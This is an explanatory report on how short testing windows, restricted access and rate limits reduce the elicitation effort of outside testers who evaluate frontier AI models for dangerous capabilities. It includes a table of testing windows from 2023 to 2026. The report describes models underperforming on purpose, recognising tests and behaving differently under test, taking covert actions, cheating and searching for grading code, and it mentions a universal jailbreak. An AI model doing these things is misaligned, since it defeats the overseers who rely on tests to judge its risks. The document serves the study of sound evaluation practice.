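# How short testing windows and restricted access limit outside testers of AI models

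## What outside testers do and what a test margin means

Before releasing a new AI model, the largest developers often let outside nonprofits, companies and government institutes test it for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon. Developers also run similar tests themselves. They publish the results in a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and safeguards, and often summarize the outside testers' findings there. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside testers often get little time, limited access and limited information. These limits matter because a model's score depends partly on how hard the tester works to get a good performance out of it.

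### The main testers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gets most of its funding from donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a good deal of free access to their models. It lists fifteen evaluation reports, from one on GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to one on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Three of them cover Chinese models, which METR tested without the developers' involvement.

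Apollo Research, based in London, looks mainly for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people who oversee it. SecureBio tests for biological risk. Its Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, many about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong.

Two of the testers are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, covers chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, autonomous agents and the strength of safeguards. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

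### From checkpoint to report

Outside testers do much of their work before they get access to a model. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes how the institute's staff design, review and approve their experiments in advance, and even draft the report, so that they can start testing as soon as a developer grants access. The tasks stand in for steps towards harm, because letting a model attempt the real steps would be dangerous. Many are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find text hidden in a target computer system. Staff compare the model's scores with those of people or earlier models.

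The developer then opens the testing window, the period in which the tester can use the model before release. The tester usually gets access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, which may differ from the version later released to the public. Testers use the checkpoint through a programming interface, sometimes with a rate limit. This limit caps how many requests or tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write) they can send in a given time.

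AISI planned its testing in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, staff spend one to two weeks on elicitation tailored to the model and some probing by experts. The deepest tier, for large jumps in capability, can take several weeks and can include studies of how much the model helps human participants. AISI described this scheme as an ideal it was still working towards.

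SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is one example of outside testing. OpenAI provided two checkpoints for a week in April 2026 and switched off the filter that normally blocks biological content. SecureBio ran its question sets, then harder tasks in which the model had to operate biological software. Three biologists with doctorates also spent a total of about 22 hours questioning the checkpoints by hand. The newer checkpoint outscored every human expert who had taken the virology test. Switching off the filter did not remove the model's trained refusals, however, and the newer checkpoint refused so often on a set of protein-design tasks that SecureBio could conclude little from them.

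Developers normally see the findings before the public does. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require testers to get written approval before publishing. SecureBio lets developers mark confidential business information for removal from its reports, but does not let them remove unfavourable results.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full ability on a task. Elicitation effort is the staff time, computing, attempts and techniques that go into that work.

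The technique that takes the least effort is prompting, which means rewording the request, adding examples, or telling the model to plan before it answers. A scaffold, or harness, is software around the model that lets it use tools and work in steps, for instance by running a command, reading the output and choosing what to do next. Testers can also let the model try a task many times and keep the best attempt, which helps a lot on tasks it solves only occasionally.

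Refusals are harder for outside testers to remove. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses a question about viruses scores zero on it even if it knows the answer. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, refused more than 90% of SecureBio's test on human pathogens, yet did better than the GPT-5.5 checkpoint on the questions it answered. Those questions may have been easy, so it is unclear how the two models compare. Testers can avoid this problem with a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse. If a developer keeps a model's inner workings private, only the developer can supply that version or grant fine-tuning access, which lets testers train the model further on their own data.

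Researchers describe a tester's access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals or limited fine-tuning, and white-box access means all internals and unrestricted fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues note that access to a helpful-only model can still be black-box, because the tester sees only inputs and outputs.

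The set-up of a test can determine whether a model passes. Suppose a tester asks a model to build a web service that meets a written specification. In a plain chat window, the model cannot run its code, so it misses a mistake in a function name and fails. In a scaffold with a command line, the same model runs the program, reads the error message, corrects the name and passes. But if a bug in the scaffold cuts off the end of the specification, the model leaves out a required feature and fails, although its ability has not changed.

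METR (2024) distinguished "spurious" failures from "real" ones in its guidelines for elicitation. Spurious failures, such as refusals and truncated instructions, have nothing to do with underlying ability, and a modest fix would remove them. METR tells testers to repair these failures or count the run as a success. A real failure, such as bad reasoning about a tricky technical concept, has no obvious repair, and it still counts as a failure if good-faith attempts to fix it during preparation do not work. METR cautioned that it had not confirmed by experiment that failures divide this way.

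The differences can be large, as METR (2024) found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks that included building web services. The raw model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, succeeded on 5% of them. The June 2023 version reached 30% in an equally simple scaffold. METR then added better tools and prompts and had the model choose among eight candidate actions at every step. This raised the score to 38%, but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The 5% is probably too low, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model.

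### Why a test gives a lower bound

When a model completes a task, it has the ability, provided that it had not memorized the solution and the scoring worked. When it fails, it may lack the ability, the tester may have done too little to bring it out, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers cannot tell which from the score alone. A capability test therefore gives a lower bound on what the model can do.

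*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) applies this to developers' own tests and recommends that they publish each result as a lower bound, along with the elicitation conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers, argues that a claim about a model's capability is only a claim about a testing configuration if it doesn't explain how the capability was elicited.

In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on simulated computer networks. The model succeeded on one, and AISI concluded that it was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended businesses once someone had gained access to their networks. It got stuck on another, where AISI had capped each run at 100 million tokens. Performance was still improving at the cap, and AISI expected a larger budget to improve it further. The failure therefore supports a much weaker conclusion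 than the success, namely that the model did not get through with that budget and scaffold. In a separate set of narrower cyber tasks, AISI found that models solved about 8% only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, so a tester who stopped earlier would have recorded those tasks as failures.

### Proof tests

Engineers have long dealt with a related problem, defects they cannot see. A proof test loads a structure above its working load to show that it has strength to spare. The United States requires one for pipelines that carry hazardous liquids. Under eCFR's *Pressure Testing*, a chapter of the federal government's online code of regulations, operators must hold the pipe at 125% or more of its maximum operating pressure for at least four continuous hours. If nobody can inspect the pipe for leaks by eye during the test, they must hold it for another four hours at 110%. A line that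 will run at up to 1,000 pounds per square inch must therefore withstand 1,250.

*Pressure Testing Older Hazardous Liquid and Carbon Dioxide Pipelines* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 1994) gives the reasoning. Any defect large enough to burst the pipe in service should fail during the test, and a pipe that holds has a "25 percent proven margin of safety" against smaller defects that grow later. The test's duration matters as well as its pressure, because leaks take time to develop. An operator with an older line could skip the new test by running the line at no more than 80% of a pressure it had already been shown to withstand. This leaves the same margin, since 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.

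The department had already imposed the margin on one class of older pipelines, and their rate of failure from material defects and corrosion was 68% lower afterwards. It credited the requirement for the drop, though a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effect of other improvements over the same years. The department also accepted only pressure charts or logs made at the time as proof of past tests, not affidavits or construction papers.

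### The overload margin of a capability test

For an AI model, the load is elicitation effort. The same logic applies as for a pipe, even though a pipe passes by holding and a dangerous-capability test reassures people when the model fails. The overload margin of a capability test is its elicitation effort minus the effort expected from users after release, so it is negative when the test used less effort than users are expected to.

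Let S(e) be the best score that anyone can get from the model with effort e. More effort never lowers S, because anyone able to use more effort can still choose a set-up that needs less. Suppose testers use effort t and users later use effort u. If t is at least as large as u, then S(t) is at least as large as S(u), so a tester who reached S(t) has found an upper bound on the score users will get, though only a lower bound on what the model could do with unlimited effort. If t is smaller than u, the test no longer gives that upper bound, and a model that scores low in the test could still score high after release.

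Contrary to the argument's assumptions, effort is not quite a single quantity, and testers do not always use theirs well. A tester with a helpful-only model has an advantage over ordinary users, who have to get past refusals and filters, but may spend far fewer hours and try far fewer kinds of things than they do. User effort also has no set limit equivalent to a maximum operating pressure. It grows as users write better scaffolds, and if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune it for as long as they like. Estimating an overload margin therefore involves judging who will use the model and how determined they will be.

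When testers cannot put in enough elicitation effort themselves, they can add an allowance to the score. METR's test protocol (2024) provides for adjusting the measured result to account for elicitation that others might do later. It also has testers consider whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve on the result. The allowance can be sensible, but it predicts the effect of further elicitation without testing it.

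Current practice is less strict than the pipeline rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on how well they justify that their elicitation is comprehensive enough to match the efforts of potential attackers. One developer received half marks because its policy listed suitable techniques but did not connect them to what attackers would do. Even full marks on this criterion would mean an overload margin of about zero.

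Outside testers have reason to doubt that they get as much out of a model as a determined attacker could. In its 2024 post, AISI wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to come close to the ceiling that "a well-motivated actor could achieve". Developers are better placed because they have the whole model, large computing resources and the people who trained it. When OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous malicious users could make its open-weight gpt-oss models, it did the fine-tuning itself and asked outsiders to review the method, because it said few organizations beyond the major labs could run such experiments. The question is how much overload margin outsiders lose through limited time and access, compared with what developers can achieve on the same model.

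## How short time, limited access and query caps reduce a tester's effort

Charnock and colleagues divide what a developer gives an outside tester into three aspects: model access, model information and time frame. Model access is what the tester can do with the model and how much of its workings they can see. Model information is facts about the model, such as the make-up of its training data, how the developer will deploy it and the results of internal tests. The time frame is how long the tester has. The scheme has no separate category for rate limits, but they determine how many test runs fit into a day, so they can restrict how much testing gets done even in a long window.

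### Time

Outside testers have to finish several jobs within a testing window, and most can start only when the previous one is done. They first connect their software to the developer's interface and fix whatever breaks. Then they run the tasks, read the transcripts to see where the model went wrong, and change the prompts, tools or scaffold. They run the tasks again to see whether the changes helped, and repeat this for as long as time allows. Finally, they check the results for errors and write them up early enough for the developer to act on them before release.

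A shorter window affects some of these jobs more than others. Connecting to the interface takes about as long in a one-week window as in a four-week one. Testers need a first run to get any result, and if they skip the checks, they may report a false one. Only the rounds of improvement are optional, so testers drop them first, although much of the elicitation happens there. Suppose each round takes two days and the other jobs take five days in total. A 15-day window then has room for five rounds and a 7-day window for one, so cutting the time by about half removes four-fifths of the rounds.

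Preparation solves only part of the problem. AISI's advance plans leave the final prompts, tool set-ups and model settings open because staff can tune those only on the model itself, so preparation helps the first run more than later rounds. AISI also keeps the tasks it uses for tuning separate from the tasks it scores, since tuning on the scored tasks would make the model look more capable than it is, but this adds runs. In 2024 AISI was considering gaining time by doing most of the testing on a similar model that is available earlier, though how similar it would have to be was an open question.

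Charnock and colleagues judge that in three weeks or less, testers can use existing tools to find obvious vulnerabilities and roughly measure a model's abilities, but usually cannot design new methods, build a scaffold for the particular model or rerun failed tests. This comparison assumes a fixed number of staff, so more days mean more expert hours. In principle, a tester could instead assign more people to a short window. That works for separate sets of tasks, which different people can run at the same time, but less well for successive improvements to one scaffold, because nobody can fix a failure until a run has exposed it.

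Few outside testers have staff to spare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes limited time and resources as perhaps the largest barrier to rigorous assessment, and notes that outsiders generally have a fraction of developers' computing budget, staff and specialized tools.

Longer windows also have drawbacks. The developer has to assign staff to support the tester and may have to delay the release. It could instead open the window earlier, but Charnock and colleagues warn that the model may then change so much before release that the tester's results describe a different version from the one the public gets.

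### Access and information

Testers can learn a good deal from black-box access, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends as the minimum for an informative audit. The paper argues that sending a model many queries is easy, that the method works for any model design and carries less risk than stronger access, and that the results faithfully show how the system would behave in practice. Most users of a closed model also see only inputs and outputs, so a black-box tester sees what they will see. But equal access is not enough for a positive overload margin, because users outnumber testers and have months or years to use the model.

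Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries can reveal a model's failings, but cannot show that it has none unless the tester makes further assumptions. Testers cannot try every possible input, so they choose the ones they think are relevant, and the result depends on how well they choose. The paper's authors also argue that testers can find more problems with deeper access, even in a model whose users will have only black-box access.

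Without a helpful-only model, testers have to spend hours on jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safety training) instead of improving the model's performance. AISI asks for the helpful-only model, the version the developer will release, and a way to switch the safeguards off. Testers can then compare the two versions to see what the model can do and how much of that the safeguards block.

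Fine-tuning access matters because safety training may suppress an ability without removing it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. A tester who cannot fine-tune the model cannot search for suppressed abilities in this way, but some users can if the developer publishes the model's weights or sells fine-tuning as a service, or if the weights leak. Even a tester who is allowed to fine-tune needs code and settings that work, which developers often spend weeks or months finding. A tester who does not receive them has to start from scratch.

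Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it helps a tester distinguish a refusal or a half-hearted attempt from a real lack of ability. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Without the reasoning and the answers, METR would have found the same scores harder to interpret.

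Grey-box access can save queries if it lets testers see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model is to produce each possible next token. A single query may then show that the model has a 1% chance of giving the correct answer. A black-box tester would have to ask hundreds of times to learn this. The saving is largest for short answers, because an agent can complete a long task in many ways and no single probability accounts for all of them.

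White-box access adds gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. Attackers use them to search for inputs that make a model fail. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as inefficient versions of this search, because the attacks estimate gradients from large numbers of queries. They also grant that some black-box methods, including handwritten prompts, compete well with white-box attacks on language models. Testers of language models therefore lose less without gradients than testers of image-recognition systems, where white-box attacks dominate.

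### Models that recognize tests

Recent models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave better than they otherwise would. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) therefore disputes an assumption behind the case for black-box testing, that a model behaves the same under test as it does in use.

In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how this changed the rate at which it took covert actions. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Testers with standard black-box access could not have run this experiment, because that access does not let them edit the model's reasoning.

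Reading a model's reasoning does not reveal that it suspects a test if the model never mentions the suspicion. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, and found signs of unstated awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for awareness that the model stated. When Anthropic used a technique called steering to suppress the internal patterns linked to this awareness, it saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Apollo Research wants outside testers to have access to the raw reasoning, activations, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards, and also to steering where the developer uses it in its own tests.

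Models' awareness that they are being tested appears to be a growing problem. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn (2025), put the rate of awareness at 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained by trial and reward. Some models searched for the grading code during tests.

These experiments are about conduct more than ability. A model could recognize a test of its hacking skill and still do its best. The danger for a capability test is sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), which the o3 result makes more plausible but does not demonstrate. Apollo says testers must assume that models' awareness of being tested is always present and materially affects every black-box result. That is a reasonable precaution in tests for scheming, Apollo's field. In a test of whether a model can exploit a software flaw, too little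 time to improve the scaffold may well be a bigger problem for the tester.

Developers have security reasons to restrict access. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, leaked records of successful fine-tuning would help attackers, and a malicious tester could misuse a helpful-only model. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks, for example with an interface that lets testers work on a model while its weights stay on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues also suggest secure rooms at the developer's premises, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency's in-person inspections of nuclear facilities. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), former METR researcher Lawrence Chan attributes short windows and limited interfaces to testers' dependence on developers. Because developers grant access voluntarily, he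 says, testers have to "stay on their good side".

### Rate limits

Outside testers often share a single rate-limited connection to the model, Axios reported in July 2026, and they quickly reach its cap.

A hypothetical tester has 150 tasks and wants to run each one six times, because a model's success varies from run to run. Each run uses 3 million tokens, so the full set uses 150 × 6 × 3 million = 2.7 billion tokens. At a rate limit of 2 million tokens a minute, the full set takes 1,350 minutes, or 22.5 hours. If four testers share that limit equally, each gets 500,000 tokens a minute and the full set takes 90 hours.

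Suppose setup and reporting take two days of a 7-day testing window. The remaining 120 hours allow five full passes for a tester who has sole use of the connection, but only one for a tester who shares it. A 28-day window with the same overhead leaves 624 hours, enough for 27 full passes with sole use or six with shared use.

The number of tokens per run also matters. If every run in the example used 10 million tokens, as some of AISI's cyber tasks required, a tester sharing the connection could not finish a single pass in a week.

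| Tokens per run | Connection | Time for one pass | Full passes in 7 days | Full passes in 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | Alone | 22.5 hours | 5 | 27 |
| 3 million | Shared by four | 90 hours | 1 | 6 |
| 10 million | Alone | 75 hours | 1 | 8 |
| 10 million | Shared by four | 300 hours | 0 | 2 |

A tester with time for only one full pass cannot fully recover from a mistake. If a bug in the scaffold cuts off the instructions and staff notice it only at the end, the remaining 30 hours are enough to repeat a third of the runs. A careful tester would try the scaffold on a smaller set first. A round of 30 tasks instead of 150 takes 18 hours on the shared connection, so there is time for only one before the full pass. A tester with sole use of the connection could fit in 21.

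These counts also assume that the connection is never idle. If staff need a day between passes to read transcripts and change the scaffold, the tester with sole use gets three passes in a week instead of five, and 13 in four weeks instead of 27. The tester who shares a connection for four weeks loses only one of six passes, because the rate limit was already the main constraint. Raising a rate limit therefore helps only until staff time becomes the main constraint.

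Caps also make rare abilities harder to detect. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of succeeding at a task on each independent attempt. The chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. The six runs in the example would reveal the ability about 6% of the time. After six failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level.

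Making 300 attempts at one task would use 900 million tokens and take 7.5 hours on an unshared connection or 30 hours on a shared one. In a week on a shared connection, a tester could complete only one full pass through the 150 tasks and then make 300 attempts at one of them.

A success rate of 1% is dangerous mainly when failure does the user little harm. Someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer can let the model try a thousand times and expect about ten successes, whereas someone breaking into a guarded network may be caught at the first failure. More attempts also cannot make up for a poor set-up, such as a scaffold that lacks a tool the task requires.

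### How the constraints combine

Charnock and colleagues conclude that the aspects of access do not appear to be substitutes, although they think one can partly make up for another. A developer that cannot offer more time could offer log-probabilities, which give precise results from fewer samples, or more information, which helps testers interpret their results faster. But they observe that testers in a short window are unlikely to be able to use much extra information, and that additional forms of model access usually take more time to use.

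A helpful-only model, a working scaffold from the developer or a set of log-probabilities saves the tester work, so it is useful even in a few days. Fine-tuning and access to activations let the tester do new kinds of work, which take time, so a developer that grants them for one week has given much less than the list of permissions suggests.

Shortages can also make each other worse. If a model refuses half of the runs in the example, only three of the six runs per task measure its ability. The tester then needs extra rounds to find a way around the refusals, and a tester who shares the connection for a week has almost no room for them. A tester with the same rate limit but a helpful-only model would not have this problem.

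### The effort ratio and its limits

The effort ratio, t ÷ u, is one way to express the shortfall. It is test effort divided by expected user effort. For the pipeline test, the equivalent ratio is 1.25. A ratio below 1 means the overload margin is negative.

A tester is unlikely to match users' effort through volume alone. Researchers at METR have argued that a reasonable upper bound before release therefore requires testers to have some advantage over users, such as a model without refusal training or permission to do a little fine-tuning. The argument explains why access matters so much when time is short, but it doesn't establish how large the advantage has to be.

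No one can calculate a single ratio of testers' effort to attackers' effort, because the kinds of effort share no unit. For example, three people might test a helpful-only model for a five-day week, using 120 hours and 13.5 billion tokens, and a criminal group might later use 2,000 hours and 1 billion tokens on the public version. The testers' effort would be 0.06 times the group's in hours and 13.5 times in tokens, and neither figure would reflect that only the testers had a model that did not refuse. Converting everything to money would produce a single number, but outsiders cannot buy a helpful-only version of a closed model, and the price of a fine-tuning run is a poor guide to what it will bring out in the model.

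The ratio also falls as user effort grows after release. Effort can grow when someone finds a new way round the safeguards or the developer opens a fine-tuning service, as AISI notes. If user effort doubled every six months, a test with a ratio of 2 at release would have a ratio of 1 after six months and 0.5 after a year.

It is also unclear whose effort to count. Developers' staff may use a model long before the public does. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that some of the most severe risks may arise during this internal use, when a test of the final checkpoint would come too late. Outsiders can seldom check for these risks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most third-party evaluations have given them no access to developers' live internal systems. If employees count as users, part of the effort to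 be counted takes place before the outside test begins.

Even a correct ratio of tester effort to user effort would not determine how much of a model's ability the tester missed. Suppose a model scores 40% with one unit of effort, 50% with two, 55% with four, 57.5% with eight and 58.75% with sixteen, so that each doubling adds half as much as the one before. A tester who uses one unit when users will use four misses 15 percentage points, while a tester who uses four when users will use sixteen misses less than four points, although the ratio is 0.25 in both cases. If returns diminished like this, a low ratio would be fairly harmless once the tester had done a reasonable amount of work. But returns may not diminish smoothly. For example, a ten-step cyberattack may fail completely until the scaffold can handle all ten steps.

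Testers can check for diminishing returns by increasing one kind of effort at a time, such as tokens per run or attempts per task, and seeing whether the score levels off. A tester limited to a single pass cannot do this because it takes extra runs. Even if a score levels off as prompts improve, fine-tuning may raise it again. The ratio of tester effort to user effort is therefore most useful for one technique at a time, for example when a tester allows 3 million tokens per run and expects users to use 30 million.

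## How much time and access outside testers have had, 2023 to 2026

Developers and testers sometimes publish how long a tester had with a model, usually in a sentence in the system card or an appendix to the tester's report. Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects these statements for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research, and Chen spot-checked and corrected it. Chen tells readers who need verified information to check the original sources.

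Four of the entries match what the testers published. METR wrote that it received GPT-4.5 a week before release, and its report on GPT-5 gives four weeks for that model. The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, includes a dated log of METR's access, and SecureBio published an account of its week with GPT-5.5. For the other models up to April 2026, the figures below are based on passages Chen quotes from system cards and testers' reports.

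Three later documents cover two OpenAI models from the summer and fall of 2026. METR and SecureBio each reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by several outsiders.

### The recorded windows

In the table, the window is how long the tester could use the model before release, and the working time is how long the evaluation took. A dash means the source in the last column gives no detail, so the tester may have had more access than the table shows.

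| Model | Tester | Window | Working time | Version tested | Access given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Feb 2024) | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | — | February 2024 checkpoint | Black-box | Chen |
| o1-mini (Sept 2024) | METR | 12 days | — | — | — | Chen |
| o1-preview (Sept 2024) | METR | 6 days | — | — | — | Chen |
| GPT-4.5 (Feb 2025) | METR | 7 days | — | Earlier checkpoint | Some technical context | METR, Chen |
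| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 2025) | METR | — | Mostly one week | — | — | Chen |
| o3 and o4-mini (Apr 2025) | METR | — | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | — | — | Chen |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | METR | Four weeks | Three weeks | — | Model's reasoning, answers to a checklist | METR, METR, Chen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sept 2025) | AISI | Under a week | — | Early snapshot | — | Chen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sept 2025) | Apollo Research | Under a week | — | — | — | Chen |
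| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (Nov 2025) | METR | Two weeks | 10 days to first draft | Two checkpoints, the later one final | Visible reasoning, answers to a checklist | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | AISI | 8 days | — | — | — | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | CAISI | One week | At least 2–3 days of red-teaming | — | — | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | AISI | 3 working days | — | — | — | Chen |
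| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | CAISI | One week | — | — | — | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Apollo Research | Under 12 days | — | Two checkpoints | — | Chen |
| GPT-5.5 (Apr 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | — | Two pre-release checkpoints | Biological filter off, trained refusals still on | Chen, SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | — | — | Final checkpoint | "Railfree" version, raw reasoning, set-up guide, answers to questions | METR |
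| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | SecureBio | — | — | Several checkpoints, including the launch candidate | Railfree version | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra (Sept 2026) | Apollo Research | 3 days | — | Near-final version | Visible reasoning for 2 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra (Sept 2026) | AISI | "Limited" | — | — | Raw reasoning | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra (Sept 2026) | SecureBio | — | — | Pre-release checkpoints | Helpful-only version for biology, filters off | OpenAI |
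| GPT-6 Astra (Sept 2026) | Four red-teaming companies | — | — | — | Feedback on blocked requests | OpenAI |

Nearly all the figures fall between three days and three weeks. Charnock and colleagues expect testers with that much time to rely on their existing tools. Only METR's window on GPT-5 was clearly longer, and METR's evaluation used three weeks of it. Google DeepMind gave its testers a "number of weeks", which may also have been more than three.

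Judged by AISI's tiered plan from 2024, three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 were enough to run the automated tests but left little time to check them. Eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 were enough to run and check them, but not to tailor elicitation to the model. This comparison is only a rough guide because AISI may have become faster since 2024.

Testers of the same model sometimes got different amounts of time. CAISI had a week with Claude Opus 4.6, while AISI had three working days.

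### How much of a window goes into testing

Outside testers have less working time than the full window between first access and release when they finish days before the release, but this gives developers some time to act on the findings. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results about three weeks later, on August 1. OpenAI had six days to consider them before it released the model on August 7. METR tested o1-preview from September 3 to September 9, 2024, and OpenAI released it three days later. AISI finished testing Claude Opus 4.5 about four days before release.

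Chen warns that access seven days before launch does not mean seven days of evaluation. Anthropic gave AISI an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 22, 2025, a week before release. In a paper that Chen cites, Stein and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week for evaluation. Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice". For Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo received one checkpoint 12 days before release and another two days later. Chen reports that Apollo's testing window was shorter than those dates suggest, and Apollo gave no formal assessment.

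The log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how a two-week window can shrink to a few useful days. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025, and a version with visible reasoning the next day. On November 7 it received another checkpoint, which OpenAI told it on November 11 to treat as final. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on November 14.

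All the results in METR's report date from after the bug warning, except in passages about the early checkpoint. METR therefore had about two days to collect final results for its draft, and at most a week before it published on November 19. The earlier days still helped, because METR had read many of the early checkpoint's failed runs and identified seven faulty tasks. It could then check how much those tasks affected the final score.

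METR also completed many runs in that last week. Its main results include 385 runs on its longer software and research tasks, with a budget of up to 32 million tokens per attempt. This was the highest budget METR had ever used, partly because OpenAI's interface had no setting for requesting several candidate answers at once, so METR's scaffold used more tokens for each action. METR had enough tokens to compensate, but a tester under a tight rate limit would have had to accept fewer runs or a simpler scaffold.

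OpenAI and METR reported the length of METR's evaluation of o3 and o4-mini differently. OpenAI reported 15 days in its system card, while METR wrote of "only three weeks". Three weeks contain 15 working days, so both figures could be right, although neither sentence Chen quotes specifies working days. The same ambiguity affects other comparisons, since AISI's three working days on Claude Opus 4.6 could have spanned five calendar days if they included a weekend.

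### Which version testers received

In 2025, outside testers sometimes worked with versions much less finished than the released model. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The versions in the 2026 documents were closer to the released models. METR tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio tested what OpenAI presented as a representative launch candidate, and Apollo tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra.

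Apollo Research wrote in September 2026 that, until recently, outsiders often tested the final checkpoint shortly before release. The table supports the claim about timing better than the claim about checkpoints, because several testers had earlier versions.

Developers can also change a model's safeguards after outsiders have tested them. AISI's experts spent six hours attacking the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final configuration. OpenAI may well have released the same weights that AISI tested, but with different safeguards.

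### What testers could do with the model

#### Helpful-only versions

METR says OpenAI gave it a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not define the word. SecureBio, which received one too, explains that such models are also called "helpful-only". OpenAI uses both terms for a checkpoint of GPT-6 Astra, "bio-railfree (helpful-only)". The "bio" prefix suggests that OpenAI removed this checkpoint's refusals for biology and perhaps not for other subjects. It is unclear whether METR and SecureBio had the same version of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's task collection includes cybersecurity, so a version with refusals removed only for biology would have helped it less.

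The railfree version gave SecureBio clearly better access than it had a few months earlier, when it tested GPT-5.5 with the model's trained refusals still in place. For GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio had access to an ordinary pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards.

SecureBio ran its question sets on the ordinary pre-release checkpoint and left the questions that Astra refused out of the scores. For some longer tasks, such as rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, SecureBio reported results from the helpful-only checkpoint.

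#### Visible reasoning

METR had access to the reasoning of GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the connection that showed the reasoning did not have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer keeps no copy of a tester's requests. This matters to testers who want to keep their tasks secret, because a developer could train later models on stored tasks, even by accident.

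METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning from two checkpoints of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Of these, 31 came from METR's research tasks and 50 from scenarios about misbehaviour. The sample was small compared with the 385 runs in the main results, and METR hoped to examine the reasoning in all its main runs in future.

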